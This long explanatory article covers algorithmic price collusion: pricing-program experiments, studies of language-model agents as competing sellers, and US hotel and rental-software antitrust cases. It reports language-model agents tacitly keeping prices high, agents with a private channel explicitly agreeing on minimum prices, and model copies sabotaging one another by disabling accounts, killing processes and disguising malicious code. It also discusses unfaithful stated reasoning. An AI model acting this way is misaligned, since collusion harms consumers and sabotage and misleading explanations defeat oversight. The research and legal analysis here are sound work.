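Two programs came much closer to the monopoly price than two people did, even in the last game, when pairs of people averaged a price of 2.84. Groups of three people raised their average price from 1.57 in the first game to 2.40 in the last, when they colluded about as well as three programs. The programs had far more practice. With the settings Werner used for two sellers, a program would still choose at random half of the time after about 69 million rounds, while the people played only 53.

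The mixed markets were less predictable because some people learned to exploit the programs. The programs followed a version of win-stay, lose-shift, so they returned to a price of 4 after a round in which everyone had charged 1. Against two programs, a person could then charge 3, win all 60 customers and earn 180. In the next round everyone charged 1 and the person earned 20, before the cycle repeated. This averages 100 per round, compared with 80 for always charging 4. Werner estimates that 29 percent of people played this way. With one person and one program, always charging 4 earned the person more than exploiting the program did, 120 per round compared with 105, but a similar share still tried to exploit it.

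In an earlier experiment by Normann and Sternberg, a single program that copied its rivals' behaviour made three-seller markets more collusive. Werner's program had the opposite effect when it faced two people, who mostly failed to coordinate on a high price with it. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* let people choose whether to use a program and found only limited evidence that the programs increased collusion.

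Werner's results for two sellers resemble those from Germany, where margins rose only if both neighbouring stations adopted pricing software. The German estimates also compare the software with human pricing, since the stations that hadn't adopted it presumably still relied on people or simpler software. Some of those stations may already have been colluding tacitly, so the estimates measure how much the software added to margins, not the full effect of weak competition.

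### Harm, mechanism and state of mind

If the brand instrument is sound, the German prices are good evidence of harm. In the 2021 draft, pump prices rose by 4 cents a litre where both neighbours adopted, or €2 on a 50-litre tank. A government can respond to high prices without knowing how they came about. *Tackling High Fuel Prices* (Rengier and Preetz, 2026) discusses new German legislation on petrol price changes that follows an Austrian model, although studies have produced conflicting results on whether that model lowered prices in Austria.

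A court could not identify the mechanism behind the German pattern from prices alone, because learned punishments, a matching rule, a shared supplier or errors in estimating demand could each produce it. To distinguish these causes, an investigator would need the programs, their logs and the contracts with suppliers.

Prices are even weaker evidence of what the station owners wanted. An owner who bought the software to save time could have charged the same prices as one who hoped it would end a price war. Marketing material could help show what buyers expected. Kantify, a Belgian supplier of petrol-pricing software, listed avoiding price wars among the benefits of its product. But a firm may lawfully want to avoid a price war, and Assad and colleagues say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any company they mention.

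## Language models as competing sellers

Researchers studying German petrol stations had the prices but not the programs that set them. When a seller uses a large language model to set prices, the model explains each price in writing, so investigators can also read those explanations. These models learn to predict the next word in huge collections of text, and their developers then train them to follow instructions.

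Unlike a Q-learning agent, a language model has already learned a good deal about prices, customers and rivals from its training text, so it can set a sensible price almost at once. This largely answers the objection that no firm could wait for its program to learn. The model's pricing adapts even though the model itself does not change while it sells, because each request for a new price includes the recent price history and the notes it wrote last time.

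### GPT-4 in the market of the 2020 experiment

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put pairs of language-model agents into the two-seller market of the 2020 experiment, where the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. They claim to be the first to study autonomous collusion by such agents experimentally, according to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026). They chose OpenAI's GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models that reliably found the best price as the sole seller. Another model, Claude 2.1, refused the task in two of three runs, once because pricing advice might "take advantage of consumers".

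Each run lasted 300 periods. In every period, each agent received a prompt, the text a model reads before it answers. The prompt contained instructions, the cost per unit, a price above which no customer would buy, and the prices from the last 100 periods, along with the agent's own sales and profits. It also contained two files of notes, one for plans and one for insights. The agent had to write down its observations, rewrite both files, and then set a price. The model remembers nothing between requests, so the files carried its reasoning from one period to the next. The agents could not exchange messages, and they were not told that the rival was also a program.

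The researchers' main instruction to the agent was to set prices that maximise the user's profit in the long run. They then added one of two endings, both telling it to explore many strategies. In the first, they added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". In the second, they allowed risky or aggressive experiments and wrote that a seller who charges less than its competitor will typically sell more. Neither ending mentioned cooperation, retaliation or price wars.

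Both wordings led to prices above the competitive level in 21 runs each. Over the last 50 periods, agents given the second wording charged 1.69 on average, nearly halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Agents given the first wording charged substantially more, sometimes above the monopoly price, and their combined profits came close to the monopoly level.

Only the second wording includes the fact that undercutting typically sells more, and Asker and colleagues had found that such information about demand can lead simpler programs to set lower prices. But when Fish and colleagues asked fresh agents whether undercutting typically sells more, all 40 said yes, 20 for each wording. Since both groups already had the information, the endings seem to have changed what the agents paid attention to.

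A third wording changed the second by telling the agent to prefer earlier profit to later profit. Its effect was even less predictable. This preference should in theory weaken collusion, but the average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars.

These results have held up with a later model. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the first wording, and the average price was 1.79.

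### Plans to avoid a price war

Fish and colleagues then looked in the agents' plans for an explanation. Of 88,419 sentences, only 239 mentioned a price war. A program that compares sentences by meaning classified 221 of these as expressing a wish to avoid one. About 60 percent of those came from agents given the first wording, which had led to higher prices.

To test whether such sentences affect prices, the researchers edited the notes. They chose three sentences about avoiding price wars, returned to periods 2 to 13 of each original run, and replaced one agent's plans with one of the sentences. They also emptied its insights file, in case it contradicted the new plan, and had the model set its price again. Over 3,024 trials, the price rose by 0.039 on average, in a market where the monopoly price is about 0.92 above cost. The increase was larger with the second wording (0.058) than with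 the first (0.020). The researchers suggest that the first wording already inclined agents to avoid price wars, even without such a sentence in their notes.

The researchers also ran the test with four sentences in favour of undercutting, again with the insights file emptied, and prices fell by 0.038. The two kinds of plan therefore produced prices about 0.077 apart in otherwise identical situations. Emptying the file could have changed prices by itself, but it doesn't explain this difference because the file was empty in both tests.

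The prices give little evidence that undercutting a rival would set off a price war. With the first wording, an agent whose rival had charged 10 cents less in the previous period charged about 1 cent less itself. If the rival's price stayed low, the agent's cut would grow to about 2 cents. Fish and colleagues read this as consistent with a reward-punishment scheme. But a seller that cared only about today's profit would also cut its price, by about 4 cents in this market. The agents' average response was weaker than ordinary competition would produce, so it is poor evidence of punishment.

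### Who raises prices and who profits

In September 2026, Lee ran markets with four sellers, using the cheapest current models from four companies: Claude from Anthropic, Gemini from Google, GPT from OpenAI, and DeepSeek from the Chinese company of the same name. The prompt was a shortened version of the first wording. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The table shows averages for the last 50 of 200 periods, across 20 runs of each market.

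| Sellers | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 |

The GPT sellers' gain was negative because in most runs their prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers stopped buying. The sellers earned less than they would have under competition, even though they charged more than a cartel would have.

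Gemini tended to raise prices in the markets it joined. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, both well above the monopoly price. Prices then fell for about 30 periods and mostly stopped falling, except in markets with GPT. After that, when a rival undercut them, Gemini sellers lowered their price in the next period only 22 percent of the time, and Claude sellers only 18 percent. The high prices therefore seem to depend more on the sellers' opening prices and when they stopped adjusting them than on retaliation.

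The sellers that raised prices did not profit most from the increase. In the markets that Gemini shared with DeepSeek, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79, and the lower price won DeepSeek enough customers to earn clearly more. Across all the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Lee points out that this is a problem for any rule that assigns blame by conduct or by gain, since the seller that raised the price benefited relatively little and the one that profited most only followed.

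None of the seven effects of mixing models is statistically significant on Lee's main test after correcting for multiple comparisons, so the overall pattern is better evidence than any single market. The ranking of the models will also go out of date quickly, but the finding that a seller cannot predict prices from its own model alone seems likely to last.

### Whether differences between sellers break collusion

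In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that real firms differ in ways that make collusion hard to sustain. They tested this in the two-seller market with an open model from DeepSeek. A patient agent's prompt set its discount factor d to 0.95, and a short-sighted agent's prompt set d to zero. In another version, both agents were patient, but one could not see its rival's past prices. They repeated the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The percentages compare each average price with the competitive price of 1.47.

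| Pair of sellers | DeepSeek | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 (+22%) | 2.31 (+57%) |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 (+10%) | 2.00 (+36%) |
| One without the rival's prices | 1.58 (+7%) | 2.09 (+42%) |
| Both short-sighted | 1.47 (0%) | 1.05 (−29%) |

With DeepSeek, both differences removed more than half of the price increase. GPT-5-mini's prices fell too, but from a level so high that it reduced the sellers' profits. If both sellers charge 2.31, each earns about 0.24 per period, hardly more than the 0.22 they would earn at the competitive price. At 2.00, each earns about 0.33, close to the monopoly profit. Differences in patience therefore lowered GPT-5-mini's prices but probably made the sellers' coordination more profitable. Collusion looks fragile in the DeepSeek results but much less so in the GPT-5-mini results.

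Removing rivals' prices from a program's inputs could make some simpler programs charge more. When Keppo and colleagues removed them from a language model's inputs, the price fell, although they did this for only one of the two sellers.

They also report that adding sellers breaks up collusion, with price increases of 36 percent for three sellers, 11 percent for four and 3 percent for five. But they measure all of these increases from the competitive price for two sellers, and the competitive price falls as more sellers enter. The four sellers charged 1.63, which is 23 percent above the four-seller competitive price of 1.33. That increase is about the same as for two sellers, although the four sellers' price is further from the monopoly price. The three sellers charged 2.00 on average, which is the monopoly price for three.

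When a language model faced a Q-learning agent, prices did not settle within 1,000 periods and stayed much closer to the competitive level. The Q-learning agent had trained with another Q-learning agent, so this result resembles the rematching tests, in which coordination also failed with a new partner. A difference in size between two DeepSeek models had almost no effect on the price.

Firms also choose which program to deploy. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, asked whether a firm that had to earn money from the start against an unfamiliar rival would choose a program that colludes. They sorted trained agents by how well the agents had cooperated with their training partners and how well they held up against an opponent built to exploit them. The researchers then let the agents play each other and looked for choices that neither firm would want to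 change.

With Q-learning and equal costs, one such pair of choices earned the firms about 70 percent of the extra profit of a monopoly over 10,000 rounds, or roughly three months if prices change every 15 minutes. When one firm had lower costs, collusion did not last, because that firm gained more from competing. In the 2020 experiment, unequal costs reduced collusion only slightly, but both firms used the same settings.

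Instead of training language models, Luo and colleagues put a record of earlier play in their prompts. After 50 rounds, two of the six versions were stable choices. The first had a record of playing against tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the rival's last move, and advice to predict the opponent's strategy and respond to it. The second had a record of playing against a Q-learning agent that was good at sustaining collusion, and no advice. Against an opponent drawn at random from the six versions, the first earned 37 percent of the extra monopoly profit and the second earned 26 percent, while an agent with neither a record nor advice earned 11 percent. Agents whose records contained more collusion also tended to return to it after a rival had exploited them. A firm could therefore encourage collusion without asking for it, by choosing which record its program reads. But a person would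 have to choose that record, and it would remain in the prompt.

### Agents that could talk to each other

In all these experiments, the agents could communicate only through prices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents had the same wholesale cost and each tried to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

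When Anthropic removed the direct channels, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public list of offers. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but its account gives no price levels, and sellers with identical costs would also match prices under strong competition. The private messages are therefore much better evidence of collusion than the matching prices.

Anthropic attributes the pricing result to similarity, since copies of one model often make the same choice in the same situation. In another of its tests, 18 of 30 agents gave a branch of their code the same name. Such similarity could help sellers arrive at the same price, but it doesn't guarantee cooperation. In a repeated game where agents could talk and would have gained by cooperating, they all stopped cooperating at the same moment.

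The same publication also reports sabotage in a separate programming experiment. Three copies of a model had to translate the same software into three different languages, and none knew at first that the others existed. They then assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. Some disabled the others' accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' programs, or disguised malicious code as another agent's work. Copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 percent of 120 runs, while most runs with two older models ended by force or did not end at all.

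### Written reasons as evidence of purpose

One of the GPT-4 plans reads, "Avoid drastic price drops to prevent the risk of an unhealthy price war". If a manager had written this in a memo, a court could treat it as evidence that the firm kept its price high to keep its rival's price high.

The agent's plan can arguably be read in the same way, leaving aside whether a program can have a purpose of its own. The agent wrote the plan before it chose a price, and the next prompt included it, so the plan was not an excuse made up afterwards. Editing the notes changed prices in the direction their meaning suggests. Fish and colleagues also tested removing the notes in a market with a single seller. The agent found the monopoly price in all 12 runs with both files intact, in 11 when they erased the plans after every period, and in only 6 when they erased the insights as well. The notes clearly affected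 the agent's choices, although erasing the plans alone made little difference in a market without a rival.

The results from editing the notes do not prove that the agents' own sentences about price wars kept prices high, because a model trained to follow instructions may follow whatever it finds in its plans. Such sentences made up less than 0.3 percent of the original text. Adding one raised the price by about 4 cents, but agents with the second wording were already charging about 22 cents more than the competitive price. A more direct test would be to delete only the agents' own sentences about price wars and see whether prices fell.

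Lee treats the agents' notes as description, not as evidence of what caused their prices, citing a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues which showed that a model's stated reasoning need not reflect the computation behind its answer. His own data also give reason for caution. Price wars came up in 53 percent of DeepSeek's notes and 4 percent of Claude's, yet markets of Claude sellers were far more collusive. Some DeepSeek sellers undercut each other down to roughly the competitive price and then described the result as tacit collusion. In four runs, Gemini sellers stayed at 3.00, where each earned less than half the competitive profit, and called this a stable cooperative equilibrium. A court that treated such notes as confessions would sometimes blame sellers who had priced competitively.

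A model's denials are no more reliable. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT in 2024 whether it would lead a seller to collude, it said that it would not and that collusion was illegal. A plan is better evidence than such an answer because the agent uses the plan to choose its next price. An investigator can also test the plan's influence by changing it and running the same model again, if the firm has kept the prompts and still has access to that version.

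Doubt about whether an agent's stated reasons are its real ones matters less when it sends them to another agent, because an offer to coordinate can change what the rival does either way. The messages in Anthropic's game would therefore be strong evidence of coordination, although a court would still have to decide whether they bind the firms. A private plan to avoid a price war, even a sincere one, shows only what one seller was trying to do, and trying to avoid a price war is lawful in the United States if there is no agreement.

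### What a seller knows about its instructions

Telling a pricing program not to undermine profitability sounds like ordinary prudence. A shopkeeper unaware of the research would have no reason to connect this instruction with high prices, and might feel reassured after asking the model whether it colludes. Fish and colleagues stress that several such sellers could all act in good faith and still end up with collusive prices, in which case they would be negligent at most.

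A seller that has read the research is aware of a risk, and continuing without any checks could amount to recklessness. A published average can hardly give it the near certainty that counts as knowledge, because the effect depends on the seller's model and, as Lee's markets show, on its rivals' models. A firm would come much closer to knowledge if it had tested the instruction against the programs its rivals use. Companies that sell pricing tools are probably more likely to run such tests than the shops that buy the tools.

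Whether a seller was careless also depends on what it could have done instead. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, the average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04. Few firms would accept that price, which is far below the competitive level and barely covers the unit cost of 1. Lee describes another 2026 experiment, by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which prohibiting collusion in the prompt did not reduce it but outside enforcement did. A seller that omits such an instruction has therefore not clearly neglected a reasonable precaution. It is easier to argue that a seller should at least test the program before using it. Daniel Glad, a senior criminal enforcement official at the US Justice Department, warned companies in a May 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

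The choice of wording could also be evidence of an agreement. When one seller used the first wording and its rival the second, both charged more than the competitive price, but the seller with the second wording charged less and earned more. A firm that adopts the first wording therefore risks losing customers unless its rival adopts it too. If two firms discussed which instruction to use and agreed on the one that keeps prices higher, their conversation would be evidence of ordinary price-fixing, even if the instruction never mentioned a competitor.

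## The hotel software cases

Sellers that never talk to each other may still use the same software supplier, and the supplier can pass information between them. Hotel guests in Las Vegas and Atlantic City have sued casino-hotels over this possibility. Both groups also sued Cendyn, which has owned the Rainmaker pricing software since 2019. The Las Vegas guests lost in August 2025 in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Atlantic City guests won in the Third Circuit in July 2026, so their case can go ahead.

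Both courts ruled on the hotels' motions to dismiss without hearing evidence. The judges assumed that the guests' factual allegations were true and asked whether they plausibly described a violation of Section 1 of the Sherman Act, so neither ruling establishes how the software works.

### The Las Vegas claims

In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, Judge Carlos Bea (2025) set out the guests' account of the software. Each hotel continuously sent Cendyn its prices and occupancy, including nonpublic data. At least once a day, a program called GuestRev recommended prices for the hotel's rooms. Another tool added rivals' public prices. Hotels could let GuestRev upload its prices automatically, and only staff with special permission could override a recommendation, but no hotel had to accept one. Cendyn advertised a 90 percent acceptance rate, but the court had no figure for the Las Vegas hotels.

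The guests claimed that the hotels had agreed among themselves to license the software and follow its recommendations, in a hub-and-spoke conspiracy with Cendyn as the hub. The trial judge found too few facts to support this claim, and the guests abandoned it on appeal. They also claimed that the hotels' separate licences had together raised room prices. This second claim did not require an agreement among the hotels, because each licence was itself an agreement, but the guests still had to show that the licences restrained competition for rooms on the Las Vegas Strip.

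### Why separate licences did not restrain trade

The Ninth Circuit held that the licences left the hotels as willing and able to compete as before. Judge Bea compared Cendyn to a market research firm that tells several hotels that their guests like to sleep late after a night of gambling. The hotels might all start selling late check-out, perhaps at a high price, but each would still want the others' customers. Under the licences, every hotel could also reject a recommendation or use other software. The court did not accept higher prices as proof of a restraint on competition, although such a restraint can cause them.

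The court was careful not to say that optional recommendations are always legal. In an earlier case, it had upheld the conviction of a car dealers' association over a price list that no dealer had to follow, because the dealers had agreed on the list with each other. Hotels that agreed to follow Cendyn's recommendations would also break the law. With that claim abandoned, however, the court had to assume that the hotels had not agreed.

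In October 2025 the American Antitrust Institute, an advocacy group, asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the decision. In *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* (2025), the group argues that every agreement restrains trade, so the judges should have asked whether the licences harmed competition. The guests had alleged higher prices and emptier hotels. The group also says that under the court's reasoning no agreement between a supplier and its customer could ever violate Section 1. This overstates the ruling, because Bea names exclusive-dealing contracts as one kind that can.

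The group's main objection has some force because fast repricing software, unlike a customer survey, can weaken rivals' incentive to cut prices even without an agreement. Whether Cendyn's software had this effect is a factual question, and the dismissal meant nobody would gather evidence on it.

Two footnotes limit the ruling. In one, the court wrote that its analysis might change if Cendyn had shared each hotel's confidential information with the others, which the guests had not alleged. In the other, it left open whether a firm restrains trade by giving an outside company binding control of its prices.

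The guests petitioned the Supreme Court in March 2026, and the justices rejected the petition on 20 April, according to Law360's *Richard Gibson, et al., Petitioners v. Cendyn Group, LLC, et al* (2026). The Ninth Circuit's ruling therefore stands, but the Supreme Court did not endorse its reasoning.

### What the Atlantic City guests added

The Atlantic City guests kept the claim that the others had dropped, and they alleged much more about the data. According to the Third Circuit, their complaint alleged that Cendyn's software combined each hotel's current, confidential prices and occupancy with the same data from its competitors, then produced new rates several times a day and uploaded them automatically. Cendyn allegedly told the hotels that if they all adopted the software, each would gain access to the others' data through the shared algorithm and could charge significantly more than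 it could alone.

| | Las Vegas | Atlantic City |
|---|---|---|
| Claim on appeal | Separate licences together raised prices | The hotels agreed with each other through the software |
| Rivals' confidential data | No allegation that Cendyn used one hotel's data to price another's rooms | Cendyn allegedly pooled the data and used it to price every hotel's rooms |
| Recommendations accepted | 90 percent, according to Cendyn's marketing | 90 percent, allegedly including these hotels |
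| Overrides | Only by staff with permission | Allegedly only in "need and extreme circumstances", with a score for how often each hotel did it |
| Result | Case dismissed | Case returns to the trial court |

### Rising rates and falling occupancy

The Atlantic City guests have little direct evidence of an agreement, so they must show that the hotels acted in parallel and then show plus factors. They allege that since June 2018 the hotels have all used Cendyn's software to set prices, and that their room rates rose together while occupancy fell. The Third Circuit found that these two allegations together were enough to show parallel conduct, and did not decide whether either would be enough alone.

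Between 2017 and 2019, the hotels' occupancy fell by 8 percent and their room revenue rose by about 22 percent. In 2022 they rented 5 percent fewer rooms than in 2019 but charged 25 percent more for them. General inflation would account for part of that price increase.

Hard Rock, which opened in Atlantic City in 2018, did not follow the pattern. Its prices show no clear trend, and its occupancy mostly rose. Its opening could also help explain why the older hotels had more empty rooms, although one would normally expect a new competitor to push their rates down.

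The trial judge had objected that the hotels adopted the software at various times over 14 years, which does not look much like parallel conduct. The Third Circuit replied that the guests do not claim the conspiracy began when the hotels adopted the software. They rely on the hotels' continued use of it and on what happened to rates after 2017.

In footnote 91, the court wrote that AI-driven tools adapt to new data, so collusion may begin long after adoption, when other competitors start to share their confidential data. The court added that advances in AI over those 14 years make it more plausible that the ability to collude came later. The adoption dates might therefore be irrelevant, or affect only the weight of the evidence.

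This reasoning matters for any pricing program that keeps learning. A hotel that signed up in 2004 may have had no local rival on the platform, and its software may have been too simple to coordinate anything. At the appeal hearing, the guests' own lawyers said that the program at issue was not available to the hotels until at least 2009 or 2010, but the court disregarded the statement because it was not in the record. If a hotel signed up before coordination was possible, any agreement would have to come from what it learned and did afterward. For instance, it might have kept following the recommendations after finding out that they drew on its rivals' data.

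To show when such a change happened, the guests would need the software's version history, the date each hotel's data first went into its rivals' prices, and whatever Cendyn told its customers at the time. Under footnote 91, they can argue that collusion began late, but the footnote is not evidence that Rainmaker changed in this way.

### Motive, self-interest and signs of a plan

As a motive for collusion, the guests cite the years of heavy debt and weak cash flow that Atlantic City's casino-hotels had after the 2008 recession. They also allege that the market suits collusion because it has few competitors, high barriers to entry and no good substitutes for its rooms. In a concentrated market, such a financial motive is weak evidence of collusion.

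The court put more weight on conduct against self-interest. This factor is often weak too, but a casino-hotel has an extra reason to fill its rooms, because guests also gamble. Suppose a hotel can rent 95 rooms at $100 or 75 rooms at $140, and earns $80 per room from gambling. The higher rate brings in more from the rooms ($10,500 against $9,500) but less once gambling is included ($16,500 against $17,100), so a hotel that charges $140 gives up $600.

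The Third Circuit reasoned that keeping rates high would work only if each hotel knew that the others would not undercut it, and wrote that it could "think of no other explanation" than collusion. The example suggests another explanation, because a program that maximised room revenue and ignored gambling would recommend $140 even to the only hotel in town, and a hotel that trusted it would charge $140. If Rainmaker's designers had left gambling income out of its objective, the high rates would be evidence of a flaw in the software and little evidence of an agreement. The guests could find out whether the designers left it out during discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence.

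The Las Vegas guests had similarly argued that the software led hotels to charge higher rates instead of trying to fill their rooms. Bea was not persuaded, because economists normally assume that firms maximise profit. The change of strategy had no legal significance in that case without a claim that the hotels had agreed with one another.

The remaining plus factor is evidence of a traditional conspiracy. The guests allege that the hotels exchanged confidential data through the software, met at industry events, knew of each other's dealings with Cendyn and suddenly stopped offering cheap rooms to attract gamblers. They also quote a former Cendyn executive who urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom" when competition becomes fierce. The executive said this in May 2020, during the pandemic and two years after the alleged collusion began, so the remark may have had as much to do with the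 collapse in travel as with the earlier price rises. The guests also say that hotel staff attended discussions led by Cendyn on avoiding price wars.

The data exchange is the most important of these allegations. Exchanging information with competitors is not automatically illegal, but it can make price-fixing easier, and courts accept it as support for inferring an agreement. The Third Circuit thought firms rarely have a legitimate reason to let competitors benefit from such sensitive data in the circumstances the guests describe. Trade events and public knowledge of who uses which supplier, by contrast, are ordinary features of an industry.

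### What the hotels allegedly understood

The court looked at whether the people who ran the hotels had a common plan in mind. According to the guests, each hotel understood that its recommended rates drew on confidential data from all of them, and that the others knew this too. The Third Circuit concluded that each hotel could plausibly have committed to a shared plan to use Cendyn's rates, "knowing that their competitors would not lower their room rates".

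If each hotel knew that the others had received the same proposal, their separate decisions could amount to an agreement among them (the "rim" of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy), as the film distributors' decisions did in *Interstate Circuit*. Here the proposal would be Cendyn's alleged promise of higher prices for everyone if all the hotels joined.

The inference has a gap, though, because a hotel may know that its rivals contribute data without knowing that they will charge the recommended rates. The 90 percent figure could close the gap if the hotels had seen it and believed that it applied to their rivals. But high acceptance may have an innocent cause. As Bea noted, a hotel might follow recommendations because it trusts them or because that is easy. If the override logs showed that the hotels mostly overrode rates that seemed too low and left high ones alone even when their rooms were empty,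 that would be better evidence of a common plan than the average acceptance rate.

The hotels argued that they could not have agreed on prices because each had the final say over its own prices. The Third Circuit responded by citing a Supreme Court precedent under which competitors fix prices once they agree on them, even if they don't always comply. The court accepted that guests might lose a case if the hotels routinely departed from the software's recommendations.

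None of this requires the software to intend anything. The court called Rainmaker an alleged "single decision-maker" but expressly drew no conclusions about how the program works, and it relied on what the hotels knew. If Cendyn had pooled the data without telling the hotels, room rates might have risen just as much, but the guests would have lacked their main reason for inferring an agreement among the hotels. Sales presentations, contracts and emails may therefore be better evidence of the hotels' state of mind than the code. The code and data would show whether the hotels' beliefs about the software were true.

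### Suing over software that nobody outside has seen

The trial judge had also faulted the guests for not explaining how the algorithm passed information between hotels. The Third Circuit said this amounted to expecting them to explain proprietary software before discovery. At this stage they needed only enough facts to make it reasonable to expect that discovery would turn up evidence of an agreement.

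This matters especially for software that learns. A customer can see a room rate but not the data or objective behind it, and even the supplier may have to run tests to find out why its program set a particular price. If plaintiffs had to describe the mechanism in their complaint, they could rarely sue unless someone inside the company had leaked the details.

The rule makes a case depend heavily on how the complaint is worded. Both groups of guests sued over Cendyn's products without having inspected the software, but only one alleged that Cendyn pooled the hotels' data. The software may have worked differently in the two cities or changed over time, but the lawyers may also have made different guesses.

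Discovery will have to establish what pooling means in practice. Cendyn could have fed one hotel's current occupancy directly into the calculation of a rival's rates, which is roughly what the Atlantic City guests allege. A supplier could also train one program on every hotel's past records, then give it only one hotel's current data when pricing that hotel's rooms. Rivals' records would still have influenced the price, but nobody could work out a rival's occupancy from that price. In its footnote on sharing confidential information, the Ninth Circuit did not say whether this would count as sharing.

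### Spreadsheets, surveys and a man named Bob

The best-known objection to the lawsuits comes from the International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre that supported the hotels in both. In *ICLE Amicus to 3rd Circuit in Cornish-Adebiyi v Caesars Entertainment Inc*, it asks whether petrol stations would break the law by using Excel spreadsheets with the same pricing formulas. It asks the same about retailers that buy the same market surveys and manufacturers that plan output with the same forecasting software. In its earlier brief in the Las Vegas case, the centre argued that automating a lawful activity does not make it unlawful. It also said the guests conceded that hotels frequently overrode the recommendations, and warned that companies could face triple damages merely for licensing the same software as a competitor.

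The Third Circuit said the warning was "well taken" but found that the comparison left out most of what the guests allege. A spreadsheet on one station's computer does not collect another station's confidential sales and turn them into a price for both. The court preferred an analogy from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the Federal Trade Commission. She said that if "a guy named Bob" may not collect confidential pricing strategies from every firm in a market and then tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably may not either.

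The court's answer is convincing if the allegations are true, since spreadsheets and surveys leave each firm to decide for itself without its rivals' secrets. The Bob example is less useful for deciding whether the firms agreed. If Bob tricked each firm into thinking he worked for no one else, he would still be coordinating their prices, but the firms would have no common plan.

Better information doesn't always raise prices, either. The Third Circuit cites a 2019 study by the economists Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker, who found that accurate demand forecasts make undercutting more tempting when customers are willing to pay a lot. A hotel that learns from pooled data that the city will be full next weekend might raise its rate, or lower it to take guests from its rivals. The plaintiffs will need evidence of what Rainmaker recommended when it expected high demand.

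### How far the rulings conflict

Law firms disagree about whether the two decisions conflict. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) finds them "largely reconcilable", because the guests pressed different claims, alleged different uses of data and described different limits on overrides. *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels* (Goerlich, Powell and colleagues, 2026) says the rulings arguably create a circuit split, because two courts reached opposite results on the same supplier, industry and core facts.

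The first reading seems closer to the opinions. The Ninth Circuit never decided whether the Las Vegas hotels had agreed with each other, and it expressly set aside the case of shared confidential data. It also wrote that an agreement to follow Cendyn's recommendations would harm competition, the theory the Third Circuit later accepted. But the Third Circuit treated high acceptance rates and emptier hotels as signs of collusion, while the Ninth Circuit saw them as compatible with independent business decisions. Another court could follow both on the law and still be unsure what to infer from such facts.

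Trial courts have reached different results. Arnold & Porter list cases against the rental software companies RealPage and Yardi that survived motions to dismiss, and one against the travel technology company Amadeus that an Illinois judge dismissed in March 2026. In *Third Circuit Revives Pricing Algorithm Collusion Claims Against Casino Hotel Owners*, Kully and Kadoura (2026) see an emerging consensus that the pooling of non-public data matters most. The Justice Department has supported the plaintiffs in several such cases, including both hotel cases, under the Biden and Trump administrations.

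The Supreme Court may get another chance to rule. It turned down the Las Vegas guests before the Third Circuit had decided the Atlantic City case. In August 2026 Goerlich and colleagues expected the Atlantic City hotels to petition the Court, although the justices often prefer to wait for a fuller factual record. A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit Reverses Dismissal Of Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Atlantic City Casino-Hotels* (2026), dated 1 September, reports that the case is returning to the trial court and mentions no further appeal. The guests will need evidence for their allegations there, and the Third Circuit warned them that the burden will be higher.

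### Programs that learn separately

Neither ruling covers a case like the 2020 experiment, where two programs with no common supplier learned to keep prices high. Suppose two hotels each train their own program on their own bookings and the rates that rivals post online. Nobody pools confidential data or proposes a joint plan, and neither hotel needs to know what software the other uses. When the Third Circuit wrote that AI can help competitors coordinate "without ever communicating with each other", it was describing software through which they share information.

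Hotels that buy separate copies of the same program are a closer case, since two copies that experiment in sync can raise prices without sharing any data. The Ninth Circuit would treat choosing the same product as parallel conduct, and the Third Circuit distinguished the Atlantic City allegations from the mere use of identical formulas. Under both rulings, hotels seem free to use the same program unless they chose it together or each joined a plan knowing that it depended on the others.

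## The RealPage settlement and other rules on pricing software

The Atlantic City hotel guests still have to prove that the hotels agreed with each other. Some regulators and legislators have tried to make such proof unnecessary by regulating the data a pricing program uses, how it responds to rivals or what prices it sets. How much a rule achieves depends on why prices are high. Prices may be high because two programs have learned to respond to each other's price cuts, because they misjudge what other prices would earn, or because a common supplier uses each seller's confidential data to set prices for that seller's rivals.

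### The case against RealPage

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends apartment rents. By its own estimate, it controls at least 80 percent of the US market for such software. The Justice Department and a group of states sued it in August 2024 and added six large landlords as defendants in January 2025. In the amended complaint (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al*, 2025), the plaintiffs allege that landlords sent RealPage private data every day, including the rents in signed leases and future occupancy, and that RealPage combined the data and used it to recommend rents to competing landlords.

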